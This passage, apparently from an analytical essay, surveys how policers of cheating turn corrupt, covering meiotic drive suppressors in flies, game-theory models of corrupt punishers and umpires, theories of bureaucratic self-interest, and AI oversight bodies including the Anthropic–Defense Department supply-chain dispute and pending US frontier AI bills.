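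Segregation Distorter provides better evidence for the parliament of genes. It sits on chromosome 2 and kills sperm that carry a vulnerable version of the same chromosome. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, tested 90 strains of flies from North Carolina and found suppressors in more than half of them. Many of the suppressors were on the X or chromosome 3, where genes gain nothing when one version of chromosome 2 survives over another. Males with Segregation Distorter averaged 225 offspring if they had one strong suppressor on the X and 104 if they did not.

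That difference is large enough to explain why selection would favour the suppressor wherever the driver is present. But suppressors are also common in a Texas population without the driver, so some may have spread for other reasons and happened to block the drive.

### The damage that suppression can do

A suppressor can restore fair transmission and still leave the animal in poor health. In North Africa, about a fifth of the X chromosomes of the fly *Drosophila subobscura* carry a driver that kills Y-bearing sperm. Lyth, Manser and colleagues (2023) reported in *A selfish genetic element and its suppressor causes gross damage to testes* that the damage was worst in males with both the driver and its suppressor. A revised summary in *Data for: A selfish genetic element and its suppressor* (2023) replaced "gross damage" with "abnormalities", but still reported them most often in males with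 both.

Other results from the same fly are mixed. In *The suppression of a selfish genetic element increases a male's mating success*, Lyth, Betancourt and colleagues (2023) gave each male two hours with a female. Males with a suppressed driver mated in 71% of trials, compared with 59% for ordinary males and 56% for males with an active driver. All the suppressing males came from one strain, so another gene in that strain may have made them more successful.

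Lyth, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura*, found that even fully suppressed males had low fertility and that many of their offspring's eggs failed to hatch. Some crosses overcorrected the sex ratio and produced too many sons. They suggest that these drawbacks may explain why only about 13.5% of the lines they tested could suppress the driver. The experiments don't show how much of the harm comes from the suppressor and how much from a driver that it has only partly disabled.

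Suppressing cheating genes may also weaken an animal's defence against transposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. Many suppressors work through small RNAs, which cells also use to silence transposons. Presgraves and colleagues suggest that if a cell can handle only so many small RNAs, silencing more drivers may mean silencing fewer transposons. Some evidence from *Drosophila melanogaster* supports this possibility.

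Drivers also evolve ways around their suppressors, and new suppressors follow. The gene family that includes Dox has grown to between 5 and 12 copies in each of three closely related fly species, while more distant relatives have none. Presgraves and colleagues argue that repeated rounds of drive and suppression explain many odd features of genomes, including the rapid evolution of the DNA that cells use to pull chromosomes apart. The case is strong for some gene families but less settled for larger changes. For example, nobody has confirmed that drive was important in establishing the inversions that distinguish species.

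Some drivers persist without any known suppressor. The t-haplotype in house mice gets into 90% to 100% of a male carrier's offspring, yet biologists have not established that any gene suppresses it. According to *Ancient gene drives*, a sex-ratio driver in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* seems to have kept the same geographical pattern for at least 80 years with no sign of suppression. *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome* (Ridges, Bladen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the fly driver's structure probably reflects earlier suppression by other genes, which it escaped.

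A selfish chromosome may use the body's own policing against its rivals. *Selfish chromosomes exploit a germline checkpoint to eliminate competing gametes* (Ridges, Bladen and King, 2026) reports that selfish chromosomes in fruit flies could not eliminate the sperm they targeted without a particular gene, which males do not need to be fertile. That gene may be part of a checkpoint that normally removes defective sperm. If so, the selfish chromosomes gain an advantage by making the checkpoint remove healthy competing sperm.

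Once a suppressor is established, losing it can be worse than never having had it. *Drosophila melanogaster* males are fertile if they have both the driver Stellate and its suppressor, or neither, but males with Stellate alone are sterile. In Scott and West's model, a suppressor that switches on only in the driver's presence eventually eliminates the driver, whereas one that is always on spreads to the whole population but can leave the silenced driver in the genome indefinitely. According to *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, if such a population breeds with another that lacks the suppressor, the driver may become active again in the hybrids and may make the males sterile.

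## In game theory, when do policers turn corrupt and what keeps them honest?

Biologists can rarely measure what a policer gains by cheating, but game theorists set that value in their models, so they can calculate when corrupt policers do better than honest ones and what happens to everybody else. Most of them use evolutionary game theory, in which a population plays the same game repeatedly and strategies that earn more become more common, either because their players have more offspring or because other players copy them. A population is stable if a few newcomers with a different strategy would earn less than everyone else and so fail to spread.

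### Cheats with badges

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán's 2011 "corruption game" addressed an old puzzle about punishment. Punishing cheats takes effort and may provoke revenge, so players who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than players who do both. Honest punishers should therefore die out, and cheating should return. In the corruption game, punishers can cheat too, and they get a lighter penalty than ordinary cheats, which offsets the effort and risk of punishing. The corrupt punishers kept other players cooperating, and sometimes the population as a whole was better off. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán suggested that economic policy might "use corruption to the advantage of a society" by always punishing the punishers more lightly than everyone else.

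Duéñez-Guzmán then came to nearly the opposite conclusion with Sadedin in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (2012). They noted that real societies with more corruption tend to have more crime and less trust. They changed the game so that each cooperator makes a tiny payment, e, to any punisher it meets. The payment could be a tax, or just respect, since people who show anger at injustice often gain status.

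Their game has four strategies. Cooperators and defectors never punish. Honest punishers cooperate and punish every cheat they meet, while corrupt punishers cheat and also punish every cheat they meet. Each row of the table gives what a player with that strategy earns from meeting each kind of partner:

| | Cooperator | Defector | Honest punisher | Corrupt punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | r | −s | r − e | −s − e |
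| Defector | t | 0 | t − p | −p |
| Honest punisher | r + e | −s − c | r | −s − c |
| Corrupt punisher | t + e | −c | t − q | −q − c |

Here r is the reward for cooperating with each other, t is what a cheat gets from a cooperative partner, and s is what that partner loses. Punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by c. The penalty is p for an ordinary defector and q for a corrupt punisher.

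A corrupt population is stable when p > q + c, because a defector among corrupt punishers loses p, while another corrupt punisher loses q + c (last column). In other words, the leniency that corrupt punishers receive must exceed what they lose by punishing. A population of honest punishers is stable when p and q are both greater than t − r, the extra amount a player gains by cheating a cooperative partner. A population of defectors is always stable, so the model doesn't guarantee that policing will start.

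In their simulations, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin set t = 4, r = 2, s = 1, c = 0.2 and e = 0.01. Suppose the penalty for ordinary defectors, p, is 6. The last two columns below are calculated from the mix at which cooperators and corrupt punishers earn the same.

| Penalty for corrupt punishers (q) | Is corruption stable? | Is honest punishment stable? | Corrupt population | Average payoff in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
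| 1 | Yes | No | 91% corrupt punishers, 9% cooperators | −0.75 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 32% corrupt punishers, 68% cooperators | 1.02 |
| 6 | No | Yes | None | None |

A population of honest punishers averages 2, and a population of defectors averages 0. When q is 5, corrupt policing therefore provides about half the benefit of full cooperation. When q is 1, everyone is worse off than with no policing, because nearly everyone is a policer and they mostly punish each other. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, corrupt policing resembles weak capture when q is 5 and strong capture when q is 1.

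When q is 5, the outcome depends on the population's initial makeup. Across the penalties that Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin simulated, populations that began with almost all corrupt punishers became honest in at most 80% of runs. They did so most often when p and q were similar. Populations that began with honest punishers always stayed honest if both penalties were above 2. Populations that began with almost all cooperators never became honest and ended in either general cheating or corruption.

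In a real institution, p is what an ordinary rule-breaker stands to lose, and q is what an enforcer stands to lose for the same offence. Punishers in the model catch every cheat they meet, so outside the model it probably makes sense to multiply each penalty by the chance that anyone imposes it. An inspector who could go to prison, but whom nobody investigates, has a q close to zero.

The hopeful result depends on two assumptions. The first is the payment e. Without it, honest punishers earn no more than cooperators even when nobody cheats, and cooperators can gradually replace them by chance. The same can happen if some cooperators refuse to pay. The second assumption is that corrupt punishers punish each other. If they agreed not to, two of them would earn 0 from meeting, and any newcomer would earn less than 0 by the payoffs in the table, so corruption would be stable however large q was.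 A high penalty for corrupt officials may therefore achieve little if other corrupt officials must impose it.

*Hypocrisy and Corruption* (2018) also connects honest policing with equality. In its model, powerful individuals find it easier both to punish others and to escape punishment. When differences in power were large, a selfish and powerful minority kept everyone else altruistic, while altruists punished collectively when power was more equal. Altruism can be common in both cases, so a well-behaved population is not much evidence that its policers are honest.

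### Why honesty breeds neglect

*Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models policers who take bribes, rather than cheating on their own account like the corrupt policers discussed so far. Two players meet, and each can spend 0.5 to give the other 1. Each also pays an umpire 0.2. An honest umpire fines cheats 2, while a corrupt one lets them go for a bribe of 0.2. A player can pay 0.1 to find out in advance which kind of umpire it has, and can then refuse to play.

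When all the umpires are honest, two cooperators each get a payoff of 0.3. A cooperator that checks the umpire gets only 0.2 and learns nothing useful, so players stop checking.

Corrupt umpires then do as well as honest ones, because nobody is offering bribes. A few appear by chance. Occasionally a cheat checks the umpire first and plays only if it is corrupt, which gives corrupt umpires a small advantage. Once corrupt umpires are common, a player earns 0.6 by cheating a cooperator and only 0.3 by cooperating with one, so cooperation collapses.

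Checking becomes worthwhile again, and with only corrupt umpires left, the players settle at 75% cooperators who check and 25% cheats who don't. A corrupt umpire receives 0.8 when two cheats meet and nothing otherwise. Two cheats meet in one pair in 16, so it averages 0.05 per pair. An honest umpire would receive 0.4 from every pair, so honesty spreads, cooperation recovers, and players stop checking again.

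This recovery happens only if checking is cheap enough. The cost of checking has to be less than

√(fee × (fee + bribe))

which is about 0.28 with these figures. If checking costs more than that, too few cooperators check, and corrupt umpires keep enough business to hold out against honest ones.

Lee and colleagues also calculated how honest the umpires are in the long run, if players and umpires very rarely try new strategies and do so equally often as groups. With N umpires, the ratio of honest to corrupt is

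(19N + 87) : 109

For ten umpires, the formula gives a ratio of honesty to corruption of 2.54 to 1. A simulation with ten umpires and 50 players gave 2.15 to 1, so umpires were honest a little over two-thirds of the time. The sizes of the fine and the bribe don't affect the formula, as long as players gain from cheating under a corrupt umpire but not under an honest one.

The number of umpires matters for a rather artificial reason. Corrupt umpires first take over by luck, when they earn the same as honest ones, and luck takes longer to change a large group than a small one. With 5,000 players, 1,000 umpires and more experimentation, the simulated cycles gave way to a steady level of corruption. The ratio therefore shouldn't be taken as a forecast for any real institution. The tendency to neglect checking an honest policer is more convincing, because it requires only that checking takes effort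 and seems unnecessary when policers are honest. Lee and colleagues admit that documented cycles of corruption are hard to find, perhaps because delays and chance events obscure them.

The recovery depends on players being able to opt out. Corrupt umpires lose income because cooperators refuse to pay them, much as a company might avoid a country with corrupt courts. A tax-funded agency that firms have to deal with would not lose its income this way.

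### When a weaker central punisher does better

People who punish cheats themselves may also keep a corrupt policer in check. Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2014), in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, studied groups of five players drawn from a population of 100. Each player can put 1 into a common pot, which is tripled and shared equally among the group. Some players, the pool-punishers, also pay 0.7 towards a central authority that fines anyone who hasn't helped fund it. Peer-punishers contribute to the pot but punish cheats on their own, at a cost of 0.7 per cheat. Players can also stay out of the game for a small fixed income.

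In earlier models without bribery, pool-punishers usually took over and cooperation was secure. Abdallah and colleagues added corruptors, who contribute nothing to the pot and pay the central authority 0.35 to avoid punishment, compared with the 1.7 that an honest pool-punisher pays.

With weak central punishment, peer-punishers made up about 93% of the population in the long run, and about 95% of all players contributed to the pot. With strong central punishment, the population was 35% pool-punishers, 20% non-participants, 19% corruptors, 11% defectors, 10% peer-punishers and a few plain cooperators. Only about 49% contributed.

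The strong authority did worse because its large fines drove out the peer-punishers, the only players who would have punished the corruptors. Peer-punishers don't pay for the central authority, so it fines them as well as the cheats. Once they are gone, the authority has no competition, and players who can bribe it go unpunished.

Abdallah and colleagues tested this by adding a seventh strategy, hybrid punishers, who pay for the central authority and also punish cheats themselves, so the authority has no reason to fine them. Hybrid punishers made up 96% of the population even when central punishment was strong, and cooperation stayed high. In this model, strong central punishment therefore does harm only if the authority uses it against people who punish cheats independently. People who pay taxes and also sue polluters or serve on juries are real examples of hybrid punishers.

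The model gives no reason to want a central authority, because strong central punishment produced no more cooperation than peer punishment alone, even with hybrids. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a real authority might make fewer mistakes about whom to punish, an advantage their model leaves out. The authority also accepts every bribe automatically instead of choosing as a player would, so the model can show how to live with a corrupt policer but not how to make one honest.

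### A test with real people

Muthukrishna and three colleagues tested some of these ideas in a laboratory experiment, published in 2017, with Canadian players of varied backgrounds. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes the design. In the ordinary version of the game, players decide how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared pot, and a leader can punish those who put in too little. In the bribery version, players can also give money to the leader, who can accept it instead of punishing them.

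Muthukrishna illustrates the basic game with ten people who have $10 each and a pot that is tripled and shared equally. A player who keeps the $10 gets $3 less from the pot, for a net gain of $7. If the leader gets the same share of the pot as everyone else, the leader also loses $3. Any bribe between $3 and $7 leaves both better off. With a bribe of $5, each gains $2, while the other eight lose $3 each. If the leader can also threaten a heavy punishment, the player has reason to pay even more.

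Allowing bribery reduced contributions by an average of 25%. In the ordinary game, giving a leader more power to punish usually raises contributions, but when bribery was possible, it lowered them. This agrees with the model of Abdallah and colleagues, at least where players cannot punish cheats themselves.

The team then tried two remedies, making behaviour more transparent and having the leader invest in the pot. Both increased contributions if the leader was powerful or the pot's multiplier was high, though not to the level of the game without bribery. Both failed or backfired when the leader was weak and the multiplier was low. According to the magazine Nautilus, full transparency had no effect under those conditions, and partial transparency pushed contributions below the level of the plain bribery game. Muthukrishna suggests that players can learn from transparency that everyone else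 is paying bribes, and how much to offer.

In the umpire model, by contrast, information about corruption always helps once it is cheap enough. This may be because players in that model can refuse to deal with a corrupt umpire, whereas players in the experiment could neither leave nor replace their leader, so knowing the leader was corrupt was of little use to them.

Players' backgrounds also affected how they played. People who had lived in more corrupt countries accepted more bribes. But people whose families came from such countries but who had never lived there themselves cooperated more than Canadians whose families had been in Canada for at least three generations. None of the models described so far would predict this, because their players respond only to payoffs. A laboratory game also differs greatly from a government agency, where officials have careers and colleagues and may face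 prison.

### AI regulators as players

Several recent models of AI governance treat the regulator as a player with its own interests. In the basic model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. Regulators are funded whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement costs them money and brings them nothing, so they never do it. Raising the fine for unsafe developers makes no difference because no regulator imposes it.

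Alalawi and colleagues first tried paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. In their example, enforcing costs a regulator 0.5, and each catch earns it 1.5 after the cost of punishing. Safety costs a developer 0.5, and the fine is 1.5. If all users adopt AI, regulators benefit from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers benefit from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. The two groups can cycle indefinitely. Regulators enforce, developers become safe, regulators find nobody to catch and stop, and developers become unsafe again. This resembles the umpire cycle, except that here the policers lose interest.

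The other solution was to let users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. Regulators then lose their funding if they stop enforcing. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, they have good reason to enforce even when every developer is safe. With an enforcement cost of 5, they would lose money by enforcing, and the solution fails. The solution can even make users worse off if an unsafe product is still better than none, because they may go without one while they wait for a good regulator.

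This result depends on users learning the regulator's record accurately and for free. If they had to pay for it, they would have the same reason to stop checking as the players in the umpire model. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this problem with news media in place of a regulator. Users can pay for reliable reports on which developers are safe. When all developers are safe, users save the cost of the reports by adopting AI without reading them, so they stop reading and unsafe developers can return. In the model, cooperation fails to evolve if the reports are too unreliable or too expensive.

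Regulators have a much stronger reason to act in an August 2026 model of AI-generated misinformation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, assume that a government gains something simply by regulating, and loses something, such as public trust, if it does not. It also gets a return when users adopt true information under regulation. It regulates if

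benefit of regulating + loss avoided + return from true information > cost of regulating

In one example, the terms on the left are 6, 5 and 4 and the cost is 10, so regulation, truthful AI companies and trusting users are stable together. In another, the benefit and avoided loss are 2 and 1, the cost is 8, and the government does not regulate companies. Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives can stop misinformation alone, and that companies must also gain enough from telling the truth or lose enough from not telling it.

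In another of their examples, which is more worrying, the benefit of regulating is 10, the avoided loss is 8 and the cost is 12, so the government always regulates. But true information costs companies 20 to produce, far more than they can gain from rewards, sales and avoided penalties, so they keep producing false information forever and the government keeps regulating them. The regulator has no reason to stop or improve, because most of its benefit comes from regulating itself rather than from the results. This model has no cycle of neglect, but only because the government loses as much by not regulating honest companies as by not regulating dishonest ones. A real agency might well relax when companies are honest.

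Some researchers have asked AI systems to play these games. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gave language models the roles of regulator, developer and user, and their choices did not always match game theory's predictions. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) added media commentators as a fourth group. These experiments can reveal behaviour that a simple game-theoretic model leaves out, but they are weak evidence about real regulators, since a language model playing a regulator has no budget or career to protect.

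The way a government pays its regulators may matter as much as the amount. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, studied a proposal in which AI companies must hire government-licensed private regulators. A good regulator spends 1 unit more than a bad one on staff and tools, and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a bad one catches none. Companies can see whether their regulator is good, and many behave safely only if it is.

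Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. A good regulator deters its companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses 1. A bad regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing extra, so regulators learn to be bad and companies learn that they can be unsafe. The bounty fails because it rewards regulators for catching unsafe companies, not for deterring them, which is what makes a good regulator useful.

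Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator 1.2, and taking the money back if the government later finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. A good regulator with safe companies then keeps 0.2 after its extra costs, while a bad one loses its payment and ends up with 0. In general, the payment has to exceed

extra cost of being good ÷ (1 − k²)

where k is a bad regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. If a bad regulator caught half of them by luck, the payment would have to be more than 1.33.

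Paying this way doesn't make every regulator good. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, even a good regulator often misses something and loses its payment, so it is better off saving its money. Companies may also happen to be safe for a while regardless of who regulates them, and regulators then become complacent. A much larger payment would make it worthwhile to be a good regulator even when companies are unsafe. But it wouldn't reduce complacency, because good and bad regulators both keep the full payment while companies are safe. It would also encourage strict regulation of AI systems that pose little risk.

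The scheme needs a government that can discover what its regulators missed and is willing to take their money back. In the model, the government is not a player and always does both correctly. A real government would have to pay for its own inspectors and would be tempted to cut them when the companies seemed safe.

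## Do public oversight agencies seek power for themselves?

Game theorists usually assume that a regulator wants money and enforces the rules when doing so is profitable. Officials may want other things more, and political scientists have argued for half a century about what those are. An agency whose officials want a bigger budget will behave differently from one whose officials want to be left alone or fear embarrassment.

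### What officials might want

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to get the largest possible budget, because salary, staff, prestige and influence tend to grow with it. The legislature knows what the bureau's work is worth but not what it costs, and can't buy it elsewhere. The bureau can therefore offer a fixed amount of work for a fixed amount of money, and the legislature will accept if the deal is no worse than having no bureau.

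Suppose that Q safety inspections are worth 100Q − Q²/2 to the legislature, so each is worth slightly less than the one before, and that each costs 60. The legislature would do best with 40 inspections, which are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400. A budget-maximising bureau proposes 80, which are worth 4,800 and cost 4,800. This doubles the bureau's budget and reduces the legislature's net benefit from 800 to zero. With values and costs of this simple form, the bureau always does twice as many inspections as it should, unless further inspections become worthless before that point.

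The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought officials often cared more about autonomy than about larger budgets. By autonomy he meant a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few people telling them how to do it. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he pointed out that agencies sometimes turn down work even when money comes with it. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because drug cases would have exposed his agents to bribery. On this view, an agency defends its territory but avoids joint projects and any task likely to divide its supporters.

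Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited the book on regulatory capture with Moss, explains agencies' behavior mainly by their concern for their reputations. His *Reputation and Power* (2010) is a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines Americans can buy. In the early 1960s, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The episode made the agency famous, and Congress strengthened its powers in 1962. An agency concerned about its reputation has more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one, because the public is usually less aware of patients who die waiting.

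Carpenter tested part of this in 2002 on 450 drugs that the FDA had reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved drugs faster if they treated diseases that got more media coverage or had richer patient organisations. This is consistent with an agency that speeds up when people notice the delay, but an agency that simply gave in to lobbying would produce much the same pattern.

Suppose a legislature offers an AI testing institute the power to license models and the budget to do it. Officials as Niskanen describes them would accept at once. Officials as Wilson describes them may refuse if they think licensing would turn friendly companies hostile. Those Carpenter describes would consider whether approving a model that later causes a disaster would embarrass them more than delaying one that everybody is waiting for.

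### How well the budget claim has done

If officials pursue budgets for personal gain, people in growing agencies should do better than people in stagnant ones. In 1989, Johnson and Libecap found at most a weak link between a US federal agency's growth and its employees' salaries. Dolan reported in 2002 that senior federal executives wanted less government spending than the general public did in most areas, including areas their own departments handled. But executives can give any answer on a survey without consequence, and one who does think the government spends too much may still fight for a larger budget at work.

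Blais and Dion reviewed two decades of evidence in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). They concluded that officials generally ask for more money, but found much less sign that officials gain personally when they get it. In the same volume, Niskanen retreated to the view that officials maximise only the discretionary part of the budget, which is whatever remains after the work has been paid for at its lowest possible cost. This view is more plausible but harder to test, because outsiders rarely know the lowest possible cost.

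Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued in 1991 that senior officials would rather advise ministers from a small office than run a large organisation that pays out benefits. Britain began moving such work into separate agencies in 1988, and by the late 1990s about three-quarters of its civil servants worked in them. The senior officials who lost most of their staff put up little resistance. But Margaret Thatcher's government ordered the change, so the change is only weak evidence of what the officials wanted.

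The simple version of Niskanen's theory is therefore probably wrong. But officials can still be self-interested in the ways Wilson and Carpenter describe, which don't show up in a budget.

### How an agency's work spreads

An agency's work can spread beyond its original purpose even without an ambitious boss. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, US states and cities set up fusion centres, where local police and federal agencies were supposed to share intelligence about terrorism. A Senate subcommittee's 2012 investigation found that the Department of Homeland Security could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centres since 2003. Over 13 months in 2009 and 2010, the centres produced 610 draft reports, and the department's reviewers cancelled 188 of them. Of the 386 unclassified reports that the department published, only 94 had any connection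 to terrorism, and many of the others were about smuggling.

The department called the investigation out of date and misleading. The figures cover only one kind of report, and some of the work on ordinary crime may have been useful. Still, many centres had officially widened their mission to all crimes and all hazards. The most likely reason is that local police saw hardly any terrorism and a great deal of other crime, so they used the centres for the problems they had.

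An agency set up to prevent AI catastrophes would be in a similar position. With luck it would see very few catastrophes, but it would encounter scams, faulty chatbots and unfair hiring software every week.

### Who has moved the existing AI bodies?

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023 and took its name that November. It tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, but it depends on companies to cooperate and cannot punish them. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, announced a new team on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its remit had narrowed towards security while its resources grew. Wilson would expect an agency to be glad to lose such divisive subjects,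 but ministers, not the institute, removed them.

The US body has changed direction more sharply. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's job was to test for national-security risks, make voluntary agreements with companies, examine foreign models and resist foreign regulation that burdened American firms. The last task made CAISI partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tested.

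By December 2026, the administration had moved back towards control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill to license advanced models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If this approach rests more on presidential decisions than on statute, a later president could drop it as quickly as this one adopted it.

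The EU AI Office is the best candidate for an oversight body that expands its own power. The European Commission created it within its own staff in early 2024, and it had more than 125 people by 2025. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the office, rather than national authorities, should also supervise many AI products built on those models, along with AI in the largest online platforms.

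The Commission was asking for more power for its own office. But the same package proposed to delay and lighten other parts of the AI Act, which an institution that only wanted power would be unlikely to do. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree before the office could gain that power. A single supervisor may also be more practical than 27 separate ones.

In Britain and the United States, then, politicians made the important changes. This suggests that people who worry only about empire-building officials are overlooking the politicians, at least while AI agencies are young. This may become less true as the agencies build up career staff and companies come to depend on their decisions.

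### Too weak to police anyone

An agency can also fail because it has too little power, or because somebody else controls the power it has. The US Federal Election Commission needs four commissioners to make most enforcement decisions. For most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020, it had fewer than four because the president and the Senate had not filled the vacancies. Campaigns could break the law in a presidential election year knowing that the commission could not act against them.

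Even if nobody were corrupt, a real AI regulator could end up never enforcing its rules, like the regulators in the basic model by Alalawi and colleagues. If it had a small budget and could test only what companies chose to show it, its officials might reasonably avoid fights they would lose.

Political dependence is harder to see from outside, because a dependent agency may look strong when the president wants it to act. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that within a week, the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a safety regulator that Congress designed to be independent, had moved to cut off Claude. The Commerce Department,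 which houses CAISI, also took steps to comply. This shows how quickly agencies can act on a president's order, but it doesn't prove that the same agencies would let a president sway a safety decision, because choosing software is a much smaller matter than judging whether a reactor or an AI model is safe.

### A customer with an enforcer's powers

The order came out of a contract dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

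On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

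The government's main argument was about who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could alter the model's safeguards, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. The department also denied wanting the uses Anthropic had ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

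Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. It said it had no way to change or switch off a model once the department had it. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, and it could not see whether the department obeyed them.

Two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also rejected the designation under the first of the two laws, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security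 system. The day after making the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin thought this made little sense if officials really feared sabotage.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law, passed in 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. Even if Anthropic could not access a deployed model, it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department would need new versions. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for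 refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion or deceit, and thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

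The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, so Anthropic remains subject only to the designation under the broader one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

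Lin explains the department's actions as an attempt to make a public example of a critic. Another reading fits some of the same facts. If officials feared a supplier that could say no in wartime, then compelling Anthropic, replacing it or persuading it to sign would each have solved the problem, and threatening one while pursuing another would be less odd. This reading is close to Wilson's picture of an agency defending its autonomy. Neither Niskanen's theory nor ordinary capture explains much here.

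However, fear of a wartime refusal does not explain the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. Her ruling leaves the department free to buy elsewhere, as any customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can, and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. The extra penalties could cost the company far more than losing the department's own business. Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that the measures Lin struck down would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

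In Lee and colleagues' model, refusing to deal with a corrupt umpire works because the umpire cannot retaliate. When Anthropic refused the Defense Department, the department had the power to penalise it. Being able to opt out is therefore a poor safeguard against a government that is both customer and enforcer. The department is not an AI safety regulator, and it was trying to remove restrictions rather than impose them. But the same problem could arise with any regulator that answers to a president whose other departments are buying the models it judges.

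### What the proposed regulators could do

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
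| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive power | Power to block, with the fewest set rules | No release without approval | Binding safety standards, emergency halts and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Main limit on the regulator | No binding federal safety standards; outsiders do the testing | Outsiders do the testing | Most powers start only after 18 months |

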